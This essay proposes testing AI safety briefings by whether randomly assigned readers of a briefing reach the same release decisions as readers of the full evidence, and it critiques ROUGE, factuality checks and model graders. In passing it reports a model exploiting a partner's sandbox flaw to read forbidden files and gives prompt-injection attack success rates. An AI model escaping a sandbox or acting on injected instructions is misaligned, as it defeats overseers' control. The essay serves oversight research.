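# Testing summaries of AI safety evidence by whether readers reach the same decision as readers of the full evidence

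## What the test asks, and why safety briefings need one

A safety briefing briefly summarizes the evidence about an AI model's risks for the approver, the executive or committee with the authority to decide whether to allow a step such as further training or release. Approvers rely on briefings because the full evidence is too long to read before the decision is due, and AI models increasingly help write these briefings. One way to check a briefing is to give it to some evaluators, give the full evidence to others, and compare what the two groups decide.

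An approver may have an hour and a five-page briefing to decide whether a company should release a model to the public. The briefing summarizes several hundred pages of reports, which are based on thousands of transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did during tests. Reading just 200 pages of the reports would take almost seven hours at two minutes a page. So the approver reads the briefing, perhaps opens one report at a page that looks important, and decides. If the briefing's writer left out the one result that would have led the approver to refuse, the approver has no way of noticing.

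### What the full evidence consists of

Developers publish a system card alongside a new model to describe their tests and results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. It opens with a four-page summary, and its table of contents lists sections up to page 210.

For the part of the card on dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had experts in biological and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. In the four-page summary, Anthropic concludes that the model cannot replace rare expert talent and adds that it holds this view with some uncertainty.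 The summary leaves out the disagreement among the chemists, which is on page 19.

Alignment tests, which look for behaviour that the developer did not intend, such as lying or breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), fill another 49 pages. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts for these tests. Its experts read hundreds of them, and models helped with the review. The card also contains incident reports and outside reviews. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in the partner's sandbox and read files it should not have been able to access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests of the model's capacity for AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of that risk.

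The 210-page September card is itself a summary. It relies on a separate risk report that covers all of Anthropic's models, and the August 2026 edition of that report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The first edition, in February, was more than 100 pages. Someone who wanted to read both the September card and the August report would have about 400 pages to read before reaching the raw transcripts.

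The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models. About 133 million exchanges went through in that time. To look for misuse, the company ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The finding therefore depends on the 92 transcripts that people read and on how the model sorted the rest.

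Transcripts that no one has read can contain evidence of serious incidents. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents in cybersecurity tests took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts only in late July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Even an honest writer would have left the incident out of a briefing written in May.

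### Why AI models help to write these documents

The volume of evidence and the shortage of time are both reasons to have a model draft a safety briefing. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that people increasingly make decisions about frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, under time pressure and with AI-generated documents. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, describes the same trend across safety engineering and the worry that such documents can read well even when nobody understands them.

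Models also produce and sort much of the evidence. OpenAI has AI judges analyse conversations at scale and group the problems they find into themes, and Anthropic has had Claude run alignment experiments on its own. Once a model has read the transcripts, it is easy to ask it for the summary too. For its system card, Anthropic has documented using a model as a checker. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns.

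The better example of a decision-maker who plainly reads what a model wrote comes from outside AI safety. Since April 2026 the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for asylum, has used a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the ministry checked 203 of these summaries and 45 failed. The ministry has not published its marking form, and the number of failures does not show how many of the 45 would have changed a decision.

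### The test in three steps

The test puts that missing question directly.

1. Fix one question and the permitted answers. For example: should the company release this model now, release it with further restrictions, or hold it back? Every evaluator gets the same question in the same words.
2. Divide the evaluators into two groups by lot. The briefing group reads only the briefing. The full-evidence group reads the evidence pack, which is the set of test results, transcripts, reports and analyses behind the briefing, stored in a fixed version so that nobody can alter it midway.
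3. Compare the decisions. If the groups decide alike, within a margin that the experimenters stated beforehand, the briefing has decision equivalence.

Suppose 16 of 20 people in the briefing group approve releasing the model, and 9 of 20 in the full-evidence group do. The briefing then seems to make the model look safer than the full evidence does, even if every sentence in it is true. Assigning readers at random matters because people who choose to read 400 pages probably differ from those who choose to read five, and the more cautious ones may well pick the long version.

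A test result applies only to the decision readers were asked to make. A briefing that works well for deciding whether to release a model publicly might fail for deciding whether to let the same model work unsupervised inside the company, because the approver needs to know different things.

### Scoring the text and scoring the decision

Researchers who evaluate machine-written text distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which scores the text itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which scores what readers do with it. Fluency ratings are intrinsic, as is ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with reference summaries. Testing whether readers of a summary reach the same decision as readers of the full evidence is extrinsic.

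Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, tried the extrinsic approach in finance. They collected 30 days of morning briefs and closing reports from financial news channels and had a language model write its own versions. Three experienced investors and three language models then picked stocks they expected to rise or fall, using only one text. The human investors were right 34 to 40% of the time with the journalists' morning briefs and 40 to 49% with the model's. Scoring the briefs by overlap with the journalists' wording would have penalized the model's versions, even though these investors did better with them. But three investors are too few to rank the texts reliably, and neither the people nor the models consistently beat chance when they had only summaries.

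No group in that experiment read the full evidence, which came to roughly 2,400 news articles a day. Huang and colleagues did not need such a group because the right answer was known from the market by the next morning. Someone who approves an AI release may wait years to learn whether it was a mistake, or never learn it. A test of safety briefings therefore needs a second group that reads the full evidence, because that group's decisions are the best available standard for judging the decisions of people who read only the summary.

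### Three questions to keep apart

A safety briefing raises three questions: whether it is accurate, whether its readers make the same decision as readers of the full evidence, and whether that decision is right. Answering yes to any one of them does not answer the other two.

Every statement in a briefing can match the evidence and the briefing can still mislead. In its four-page summary, Anthropic describes the new model as its most robust to date on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. That description is true, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success on the benchmark. But according to page 86, a stronger attacking tool, aimed at coding tasks, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the special protections against such attacks and in 12.80% with them. Anthropic considers the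 tool's advantages far more generous than a real attacker's, found higher rates for the other Claude models it tested with the protections on, and traces the successes to an older model that answers some requests in the new one's place. After reading this, an approver might accept Anthropic's explanations and release the model, or might want the older model fixed first. Checking whether the summary's description is true can't determine which decision the approver would make.

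Claude's review of the alignment section made the same distinction. The figures it spot-checked matched the data, and its reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy". Anthropic's staff had grouped the sandbox incident with two other observations that appear in the card only in aggregate, and the card's list of blind spots omitted some that staff had identified. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe the two observations and found neither as concerning as the incident it did report. The Next Web reports that Claude, in a similar review of the August risk report, described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Both reviews are useful, but each is the opinion of a single reader, a model from the same family as those being assessed, and neither had anyone make a decision from the document alone.

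Conversely, a briefing with a wrong figure may still lead its readers to the right decision if no one's decision depends on that figure.

A decision can match that of the full-evidence group and still be wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. At the time, the filters were off on the contractor platforms, which the company had not considered as a source of risk. In August it revised its rating for February to low. If someone had run the test in February, readers of a faithful briefing would probably have agreed with readers of the full evidence, but both groups would have worked from evidence that omitted the risk from those platforms.

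### What exists as of December 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on a frontier-AI safety briefing, or a proposal for exactly this comparison, though several published exercises are similar.

Some outside reviewers have seen more evidence than the public has. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared other materials and an unredacted version of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found that the report represented the evidence clearly on the whole. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an exercise in which METR and an internal team both had evidence that wasn't in the report. Both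 endorsed the report's assessment of the level of risk but had doubts about some of its arguments. This resembles one half of the test, since people with more evidence reached the same conclusion as the report. But these reviewers had also read the report and worked with its writers through several rounds of revision, and no second group received the report alone.

Material for a proper comparison already exists. METR posted the executive summary separately from the full text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four companies. An experimenter would only have to assign readers to one or the other and give both groups the same decision to make.

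Other work assesses the documents themselves. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula's research centre for AI security and safety, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards are, which bears on whether readers could check them but doesn't show what readers would decide.

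Barrett and colleagues come closest to testing the reader. They propose that a decision-maker show an understanding of four things: the decision, the choice of how to frame it, the system in its setting, and the justification for calling it safe. For each, the decision-maker has to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The team devised tests of these abilities for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots, but nobody had taken the tests when the team published. A pass would show that one person understands the case well enough to decide, but not that a briefing led its readers to the decision they would have made from the full evidence.

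## Why word-overlap scores do not answer the question

A computer can score a briefing's text almost instantly, while the test with two groups of readers requires recruiting people and takes time and money. For two decades, researchers who build summarizers have relied on such scores, especially ROUGE. ROUGE measures how closely a briefing's wording matches summaries that people wrote for comparison, so a high score does not show that an approver would make the same decision after reading the briefing as after reading the full evidence.

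### How ROUGE scores a sentence

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), defined the basic version, ROUGE-N, as the share of the references' n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the summary:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{References}} \; \sum_{g \in S} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g)}{\sum_{S \in \text{References}} \; \sum_{g \in S} \text{Count}(g)}$$

Here S is a reference summary and g is an n-gram in it. The numerator counts the n-grams that the summary being scored shares with the references, and the denominator counts all the n-grams in the references. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of consecutive words. If there are several references, Lin scores the summary against each and keeps the best result.

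Suppose the reference is "The model did not try to escape its sandbox during testing", which has 11 words and 10 pairs of adjacent words. Two candidate summaries score as follows.

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model did try to escape its sandbox during testing. | 10/11 = 0.91 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| The model made no attempt to break out of containment in any trial. | 3/11 = 0.27 | 1/10 = 0.10 |

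The first candidate drops the word "not" and reports the opposite of what happened. The second is correct, but it shares only "the", "model" and "to" with the reference. An approver might well hold back a model after reading the first candidate and release it after reading the second, yet the first scores far higher on word overlap.

ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, gives the same 0.91 and 0.27 when calculated as recall. More references might raise the paraphrase's score, since one of them might use the word "containment", but they would not correct for the missing "not". Lin also tried removing very common words before scoring, but lists of such words often include "not", and with such a list the false sentence would get a perfect score.

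The same thing happens with longer texts. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) used a language model to put a factual error into every sentence of a set of reference summaries by replacing a few words. ROUGE-L barely fell. BERTScore also barely fell. It compares words by meaning, using a language model's numerical representations of them, and so should handle paraphrase better.

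Omissions are a bigger worry for safety briefings than reversed sentences, and ROUGE is no better at detecting them. If a 15-word sentence in a 500-word reference reports the one result that would make an approver refuse, leaving it out of the briefing lowers ROUGE-1 by at most 0.03. Leaving out 15 words about the test schedule can lower the score just as much. If the reference's writer also missed the result, including it in a briefing does not raise the score.

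### What happened when readers used the summaries

*Task-based evaluation of text summarization using Relevance Prediction* (Hobson, Dorr and colleagues, 2007) tested whether ROUGE scores predicted how well people made decisions from summaries. The texts were news stories and the summaries were at most 75 characters long, so the figures can't be carried over to a five-page safety briefing.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Maryland judged whether news stories were relevant to an event, such as the bombing of the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. There were 20 events with 20 stories each. Trained annotators at the Linguistic Data Consortium had marked exactly half the stories as relevant. All the stories came from the top results of a search for the event, so the irrelevant ones were not obvious.

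The students saw the stories in ten versions: the full text (594 words on average), a summary the team commissioned from a person, the original headline, the first 75 characters, and summaries from six programs. The team rotated the versions among the students and collected 800 judgments on each version. Accuracy is the share of judgments that matched the annotators'. For ROUGE, the team commissioned three more summaries of each story as references.

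| What the students read | ROUGE-1 | Accuracy | Seconds per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.818 | 0.851 | 23.0 |
| Commissioned human summary | 0.168 | 0.815 | 7.4 |
| Original headline | 0.201 | 0.787 | 6.3 |
| First 75 characters | 0.260 | 0.748 | 6.6 |
| Program that trims a sentence into a headline | 0.189 | 0.704 | 6.7 |
| Program that lists keywords in context | 0.203 | 0.683 | 6.4 |
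| Program that lists topic words | 0.128 | 0.675 | 6.5 |

The other three programs had accuracies between 0.735 and 0.748. Readers did best with the commissioned human summaries, which had nearly the lowest ROUGE-1 score. The first 75 characters of each story had the highest, probably because news stories open with the main facts and the reference writers reused those words. Someone choosing summaries by ROUGE-1 would have picked these opening words over the human summaries.

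Some of these differences may be due to chance. Hobson and colleagues calculated that two accuracies had to differ by more than 0.099 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The commissioned summaries beat the first 75 characters by only 0.067, and the full text did not do significantly better than the commissioned summaries or the headlines. The full text's lead over the first 75 characters is borderline. The printed accuracies differ by 0.103, but the paper's counts of correct judgments give the full text an accuracy of 0.846, which puts the difference just under the threshold. The commissioned summaries did significantly better than the three programs in the table, and no two of the automatic methods differed significantly.

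The first 75 characters scored 0.092 higher than the commissioned summaries on ROUGE-1, which exceeded the threshold of 0.05. But readers' accuracy showed no clear difference between the two and was, if anything, higher with the commissioned summaries.

Hobson and colleagues also calculated the correlation between ROUGE-1 and accuracy across the nine kinds of summary. They left out the full text, which scored high because it is long enough to contain almost every word a reference could use. The correlation was 0.23 and not significant. With each of the 180 combinations of summary type and event as a separate data point, it was 0.18. That was significant by one of their two methods, but ROUGE-1 accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. After they adjusted for some events being harder than others, the correlation fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant.

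### Comparing readers with their own full-text decisions

The annotators' judgments were a poor standard in the second experiment. Ten participants judged 60 stories about three events from headlines, commissioned summaries and the full text. They agreed with the annotators only 70.7% of the time when they read the full text. Agreement was not significantly lower when they read commissioned summaries (67.7%) or headlines (67.3%). Since even readers of the full text often disagreed with the annotators, a summary's low score may be due to the annotators' judgments rather than the summary.

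Hobson and colleagues therefore compared each participant's decision on a summary with the same participant's decision on the full story. They called the measure Relevance Prediction:

$$\text{Relevance Prediction}(i) = \frac{\sum_{(s,d) \in DS_i} j(s,d)}{|DS_i|}$$

For event i, DS_i is the set of pairs of a summary s and its document d. The value j(s,d) is 1 if the reader made the same judgment on both and 0 if the judgment changed. The measure is the share of pairs on which the judgment stayed the same.

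Readers made the same decision as they did from the full story in 488 of 600 cases (0.813) with commissioned summaries and 456 of 600 (0.760) with headlines. That difference narrowly missed significance (p < 0.07). With headlines, most of the changed decisions were wrong dismissals of stories that readers judged relevant in full. There were 117 of these, compared with 77 for the commissioned summaries, and this difference was significant. Some headlines, such as "There he goes again!", were written to catch the eye and gave little idea of the story.

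Readers did better with the commissioned summaries than with the headlines in both experiments, though never by a significant margin. ROUGE-1 matched that order only in the second experiment, with 0.269 for the commissioned summaries and 0.211 for the headlines. In the first, it had put the headlines slightly ahead. Hobson and colleagues point out that the commissioned summaries in the second experiment contained many words from the stories, and they suspect that ROUGE is a poor guide when a good writer uses different words. Within each kind of summary, ROUGE-1 correlated only weakly with Relevance Prediction, and never significantly, at 0.06 to 0.31 depending on how many stories the team grouped together.

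Relevance Prediction is close to decision equivalence because its standard is what readers decide when they have the full text. The main difference is that each participant read both the summary and the full text, whereas the test of a safety briefing gives them to separate groups.

### It depends on the task

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, ran a larger comparison with newer summarizers and found that automatic scores can track usefulness well for some tasks. They assembled 4,000 texts: 400 news articles, 400 human summaries, and 3,200 summaries from eight systems, including GPT-3. Graduate students used the texts for one of three tasks: answering specific questions about an article, choosing which of 11 topic tags applied to it, or rating how similar two articles were on a scale from 1 to 4.

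Summaries cut the time for answering questions by roughly 60%, but when the questions came from the full article, readers of summaries gave an exactly correct answer 24% of the time, compared with 51% for readers of the article. People chose tags about as well from summaries as from full articles, in less than half the time.

Pu and colleagues checked 14 automatic scores against these results. For question answering, all 14 correlated with how useful each system's summaries were, at 0.75 to 0.99, and ROUGE-1 was among the best. For choosing tags, the correlation was about 0.5 for ROUGE-1 and less than 0.3 for ROUGE-2. The only significant correlation in that task was for Embedding Average, which compares the average meaning of the words in two texts. No score had a significant correlation for rating similarity. Because the experiment compared only eight systems, a correlation had to be above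 about 0.7 to be significant, so the results cannot rule out a moderate link in those two tasks.

One likely reason for the good result is that Pu and colleagues also graded the answers by their wording, and a question about a name or number needs the exact one in the summary. GPT-3's summaries, which tended to describe the news in general terms, ranked second for choosing tags but second to last for answering questions.

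A decision about releasing an AI model resembles both tasks. The approver makes an overall judgment, as with the tags, but it may depend on a single figure. A more basic problem is that the high correlations were calculated from each system's average over 100 summaries, and Pu and colleagues found much lower correlations for individual summaries. An approver has only one briefing, and a score that can identify the better of two summarizing systems may still be a poor measure of that briefing.

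### What researchers use now

ROUGE is still widely used. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation published between 2020 and 2025. In summarization, ROUGE and BERTScore still dominated the automatic scores, but researchers now also used language-model graders, which are models they prompt to rate a text. Fewer than 1% of the papers before 2023 used such graders, compared with 46% in 2025. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years.

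Reiter (2026) points out in *NLG Evaluation* that language models can now write better than the people who wrote the references, so it makes little sense to mark a text down for differing from a worse one. The newer methods mostly do without references and either check a summary's statements against the source or ask a model for a grade.

Factual-consistency checks test whether the source supports what a summary says. Some use a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, while others generate questions from the summary and check whether the source yields the same answers. Many of these checks can't process a long document at once, so in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) retrieved the source passages most similar to each summary sentence. They scored the sentence against each passage,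 kept its best score, and averaged the best scores over all the sentences.

The researchers then rewrote summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that kept the facts the same. All six checks they tested changed their scores to some degree. UniEval consistently went wrong when a rewrite used a logically equivalent negative. MiniCheck was the steadiest, but it also had trouble with negatives, especially in legal texts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) had already found both checks highly sensitive to such negatives. A check based on ChatGPT was better at telling real corrections from harmless rewording. However, GPT-based checks got worse when the source contradicted the model's prior knowledge, which is a problem for safety evidence because surprising results matter most there.

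Mujahid and colleagues also found the checks less reliable for claims that overlap in meaning with large parts of the source. The main conclusion of a safety briefing, such as "the risk is low", is this kind of claim because it rests on hundreds of pages. Averaging can also hide errors, since one completely false sentence in a briefing of 50 sentences lowers the average by only 2%.

Better checks could fix all of this and still miss omissions, because they check only the sentences in the summary. The claim about prompt injection in Anthropic's four-page summary would pass because it is true, but the checks would not detect that the summary omits the stronger attacking tool's results on page 86.

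A language-model grader can at least look for omissions if someone asks it to, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review a draft of its system card. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which compares 14 automatic scores with human ratings on seven datasets, gives some evidence that graders do this well. On patent summaries, a model's grades for coverage ranked the summaries exactly as people did, while conventional scores reached a rank correlation of at most 0.74. Graders also did better than conventional scores on fluency and coherence, but a consistency check called SummaC did best on factual accuracy in news.

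*Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from two graders, Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Prometheus-7B. One test rebuilt summaries of scientific articles a sentence at a time, so the grades should have risen at each step. Llama's grades for qualities such as relevance and informativeness did tend to rise overall, but at most 13% of the individual steps raised them. Prometheus's grades showed no reliable trend. Grades that usually don't rise when a missing sentence is restored are of little use for finding omissions.

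Cachola and colleagues also had 20 volunteers ask questions from their own work and choose between summaries that answered them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the volunteers' choices averaged 0.05 for the older scores and slightly below zero for each of the two model graders. Telling the graders about the reader's job and expertise did not help. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than either grader and might do better.

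Researchers often don't compare their graders with human judges. Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used a grader, 254 reported how well it matched human judgments. In a sample that Yang's team read by hand, graders matched people fairly well on overall quality but not on how useful a text was for a task.

Even when researchers compared graders with people, the people mostly rated texts or said which they preferred. Neither *LLM-ReSum* nor Cachola and colleagues compared the scores with decisions people made from the summaries. A reader can prefer a clear, confident briefing and be misled by it. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did measure decisions, but all the decision-makers were language models. Factually plausible summaries of company filings changed 31.5% of their decisions, compared with 7.0% when the models reread the source.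 Reiter says there are very few studies of real-world effects now, but expects them to become more common over the next ten years.

### What overlap scores are good for

The original argument for ROUGE, that it saves human labor, still holds. Lin noted that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of that era's summarization contests would take more than 3,000 hours of work. A program can score the same summaries in minutes, as many times as needed.

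Overlap scores are also repeatable, since the same summary, references and settings always give the same score. Language-model graders are less dependable. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that small changes to a prompt can alter their ratings, that they tend to favour longer texts, and that companies frequently update the models behind them. In Cachola and colleagues' tests, ROUGE-1 fell every time they added an irrelevant sentence to a summary, while the two graders often failed to mark such summaries down. ROUGE-2 also agreed with the volunteers slightly better on average than either grader did. Its agreement of 0.12 is still close to chance, though, and its only references were the titles of the papers that the summaries drew on.

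This makes overlap scores useful to a team building a system to write safety briefings. The team could keep a fixed set of old evidence packs with expert-written briefings and score every new version of the system against them overnight. A sudden drop might reveal that the system had started cutting documents short or had lost a whole section. But a rise from 0.41 to 0.44 would be a poor reason to give the new version's briefings to an approver.

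## How to measure whether two groups decided alike

Two groups of readers will rarely make all the same decisions, so an experimenter needs a measure of how much their decisions differ and a limit on how much difference is acceptable. The two obvious measures, each group's approval rate and the share of decisions on which the groups agree, can both look acceptable even when a briefing has badly misled its readers. To keep the first examples simple, suppose there are 100 evidence packs and each group's verdict on a pack is the one most of its members chose.

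### Approval rates, agreement and kappa

Say both groups approve 50 of the 100 packs. They may still have approved different ones:

| | Full-evidence group approves | Full-evidence group refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing group approves | 30 | 20 |
| Briefing group refuses | 20 | 30 |

The groups reached opposite verdicts on 40 packs, but comparing totals misses this because the differences cancel out. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, criticise a study of spine scans for the same mistake. The study compared how many abnormalities two scanning protocols revealed overall, not what they revealed in each patient.

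The two groups' verdicts match on 60% of the packs, and this raw agreement at least reveals the swap. Relevance Prediction, the measure that Hobson and colleagues used, is raw agreement between one person's two decisions. But raw agreement is high whenever one verdict is common. If the full-evidence group refuses 10 of 100 packs and the briefing group approves all 100, they agree on 90% of the packs, even though the briefing group approved every pack that the full-evidence group refused.

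Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two sets of unrelated verdicts would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. p_e is the product of the two groups' approval rates plus the product of their refusal rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first example p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.2. In the second, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and kappa is 0.

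Kappa has a drawback too, because it falls when one verdict is rare, even if the readers are just as accurate. Suppose two readers each give the right verdict on 95% of packs and err independently. They agree 90.5% of the time whatever the mix of packs. But their kappa, by a formula in the University of York's course notes *Measurement in Health and Disease*, is 0.81 if half the packs deserve refusal, 0.61 if a tenth do, and 0.25 if one in fifty does. The same effect appears with real readers in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* (Zanchi, Richard and colleagues, 2020). Three radiologists looking for spondylolysis, a defect in a vertebra, agreed on 99.3% of readings, but their kappa was only 0.54 because the defect was found in 0.4% of readings.

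Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors, which would matter a great deal to an approver. If both groups approve 70 packs and both refuse 15, kappa is 0.58 whether the briefing group alone approves the remaining 15 or alone refuses them.

With three verdicts (release, release with further restrictions, hold back), some disagreements are also worse than others. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, but the result depends heavily on the penalties chosen. The notes from the University of York apply it to ratings of 366 patients' health by their doctors and a health visitor. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 when the penalty rose in proportion to the distance between ratings, and 0.35 when it rose with the square of the distance. Experimenters should therefore set the penalties before they see any data.

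Reporting false approvals and false refusals separately is more informative. A false approval is a pack that the full-evidence group refuses and the briefing group approves, and a false refusal is the reverse. Separate reporting makes it obvious when the briefing group approves everything, because it then falsely approves 100% of the packs that the full-evidence group refuses. "False" here means only that the verdict differs from the full-evidence group's, which may itself be wrong.

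### When readers of the full evidence disagree with one another

Majority verdicts hide how divided readers were. A pack that 11 of 20 readers approve counts the same as one that all 20 approve, though a reader picked from the first group might easily have refused. Using every reader's decision is better, but it makes perfect agreement impossible, because people disagree even when they read the same evidence.

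Omoumi and Obuchowski's solution for scans is to measure how often two readers agree when both use the standard method, then how often they agree when one uses the new method. If the second figure is about as high as the first, the new method can replace the old one. Zanchi and colleagues tested a shortened protocol this way on 50 patients. On degenerative changes at the edges of vertebrae, readers agreed 66.5% of the time when both used the standard images and 67.3% when one used the shortened set. For all eight kinds of finding, the 95% confidence interval for the difference stayed within 1.4 percentage points of zero, inside the limit of 5 points the team had set.

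If this method were applied unchanged to safety briefings, some very bad ones would pass. Suppose 70% of full-evidence readers approve a pack. Two of them picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If the briefing is so reassuring that everyone who reads it approves, a briefing reader agrees with a full-evidence reader 70% of the time. The briefing scores above 58% because it removes the doubts that kept 30% of full-evidence readers from approving.

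The problem is general. Let p be the share of full-evidence readers who approve and q the share of briefing readers who approve. Agreement between the groups minus agreement within the full-evidence group is (q − p)(2p − 1). If we use this difference as the score, a briefing that persuades more readers to approve scores higher whenever most full-evidence readers approve. When full-evidence readers split evenly, the score is zero for any q, so a briefing that makes everyone approve and one that makes everyone refuse both score the same as one that leaves the approval rate unchanged.

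The remedy is to compare the distribution of decisions pack by pack. In this example, 70% of readers approve on the full evidence and 100% on the briefing, a difference of 30 percentage points. The average signed difference across packs shows whether the briefings push readers towards approval, and the average absolute difference shows how far they shift readers in either direction. If there are three possible verdicts, an experimenter can add up the absolute differences between the groups' shares for each verdict and halve the total. The result is the smallest share of one group that would have to change their verdict for the two groups to match.

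Chance inflates the unsigned average. Two groups of 20 in which every reader has a 70% chance of approving will still differ by about 12 points on a typical pack. Agreement rates turn out to be useful here, provided the experimenter also measures agreement within the briefing group:

$$(q-p)^2 = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{briefing}}}{2} - A_{\text{between}}$$

The three terms on the right are the rates of agreement between two full-evidence readers, between two briefing readers, and between one reader from each group. In the example, (0.58 + 1)/2 − 0.70 = 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. If each pair consists of two different people, chance differences cancel out on average.

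### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose 14 of 20 briefing readers approve a pack and 11 of 20 full-evidence readers do. A standard test finds no significant difference (p is about 0.3). The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a briefing that raises approval by almost 40 points. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that such a result can mean that there is no important difference or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one. Reporting such a result as "no difference" is a common mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

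Experimenters usually show equivalence with the two one-sided tests procedure. They start by assuming that the difference between the groups is large, and must then reject that assumption in both directions.

1. Fix the equivalence margin Δ before the experiment, for example 10 percentage points.
2. Test the hypothesis that the briefing lowers the approval rate by Δ or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that it raises the approval rate by Δ or more.
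4. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if the data reject both hypotheses.

If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

$$z_L = \frac{d + \Delta}{SE} \qquad z_U = \frac{d - \Delta}{SE}$$

At the 5% level, z_L must be above 1.645 and z_U below −1.645. Suppose 140 of 200 briefing readers approve and 136 of 200 full-evidence readers do. The difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of 4.6, so z_L is 2.6 and z_U is −1.73, and the groups pass the test. A quicker way to reach the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

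Together with an ordinary test for a difference, the procedure has four possible outcomes. With a margin of 10 points they look like this:

| Briefing group approves | Full-evidence group approves | Difference in points (90% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 35 (11.5 to 58.5) | Different, not equivalent |
| 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 15 (−9.9 to 39.9) | Undetermined |
| 140 of 200 | 136 of 200 | 2 (−5.6 to 9.6) | Equivalent, no difference detected |
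| 1,420 of 2,000 | 1,360 of 2,000 | 3 (0.6 to 5.4) | Different, but by less than the margin |

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose public consultation closed in May 2026, sets a stricter rule for drug trials by calling for a 95% interval. This cuts the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence when the true difference lies at either edge of the margin from 5% to 2.5%. The groups of 200 would fail under this rule because their 95% interval, from −7.1 to 11.1, extends past the margin. The stricter rule seems the better default for a decision as serious as the release of a frontier model.

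These calculations treat every decision as independent. When many people read the same pack, or one person reads several, their decisions tend to be correlated and the simple interval is too narrow. Zanchi's team had this problem because each patient had several vertebrae. They resampled whole patients 1,000 times and recalculated the result each time. An experimenter could do the same with packs.

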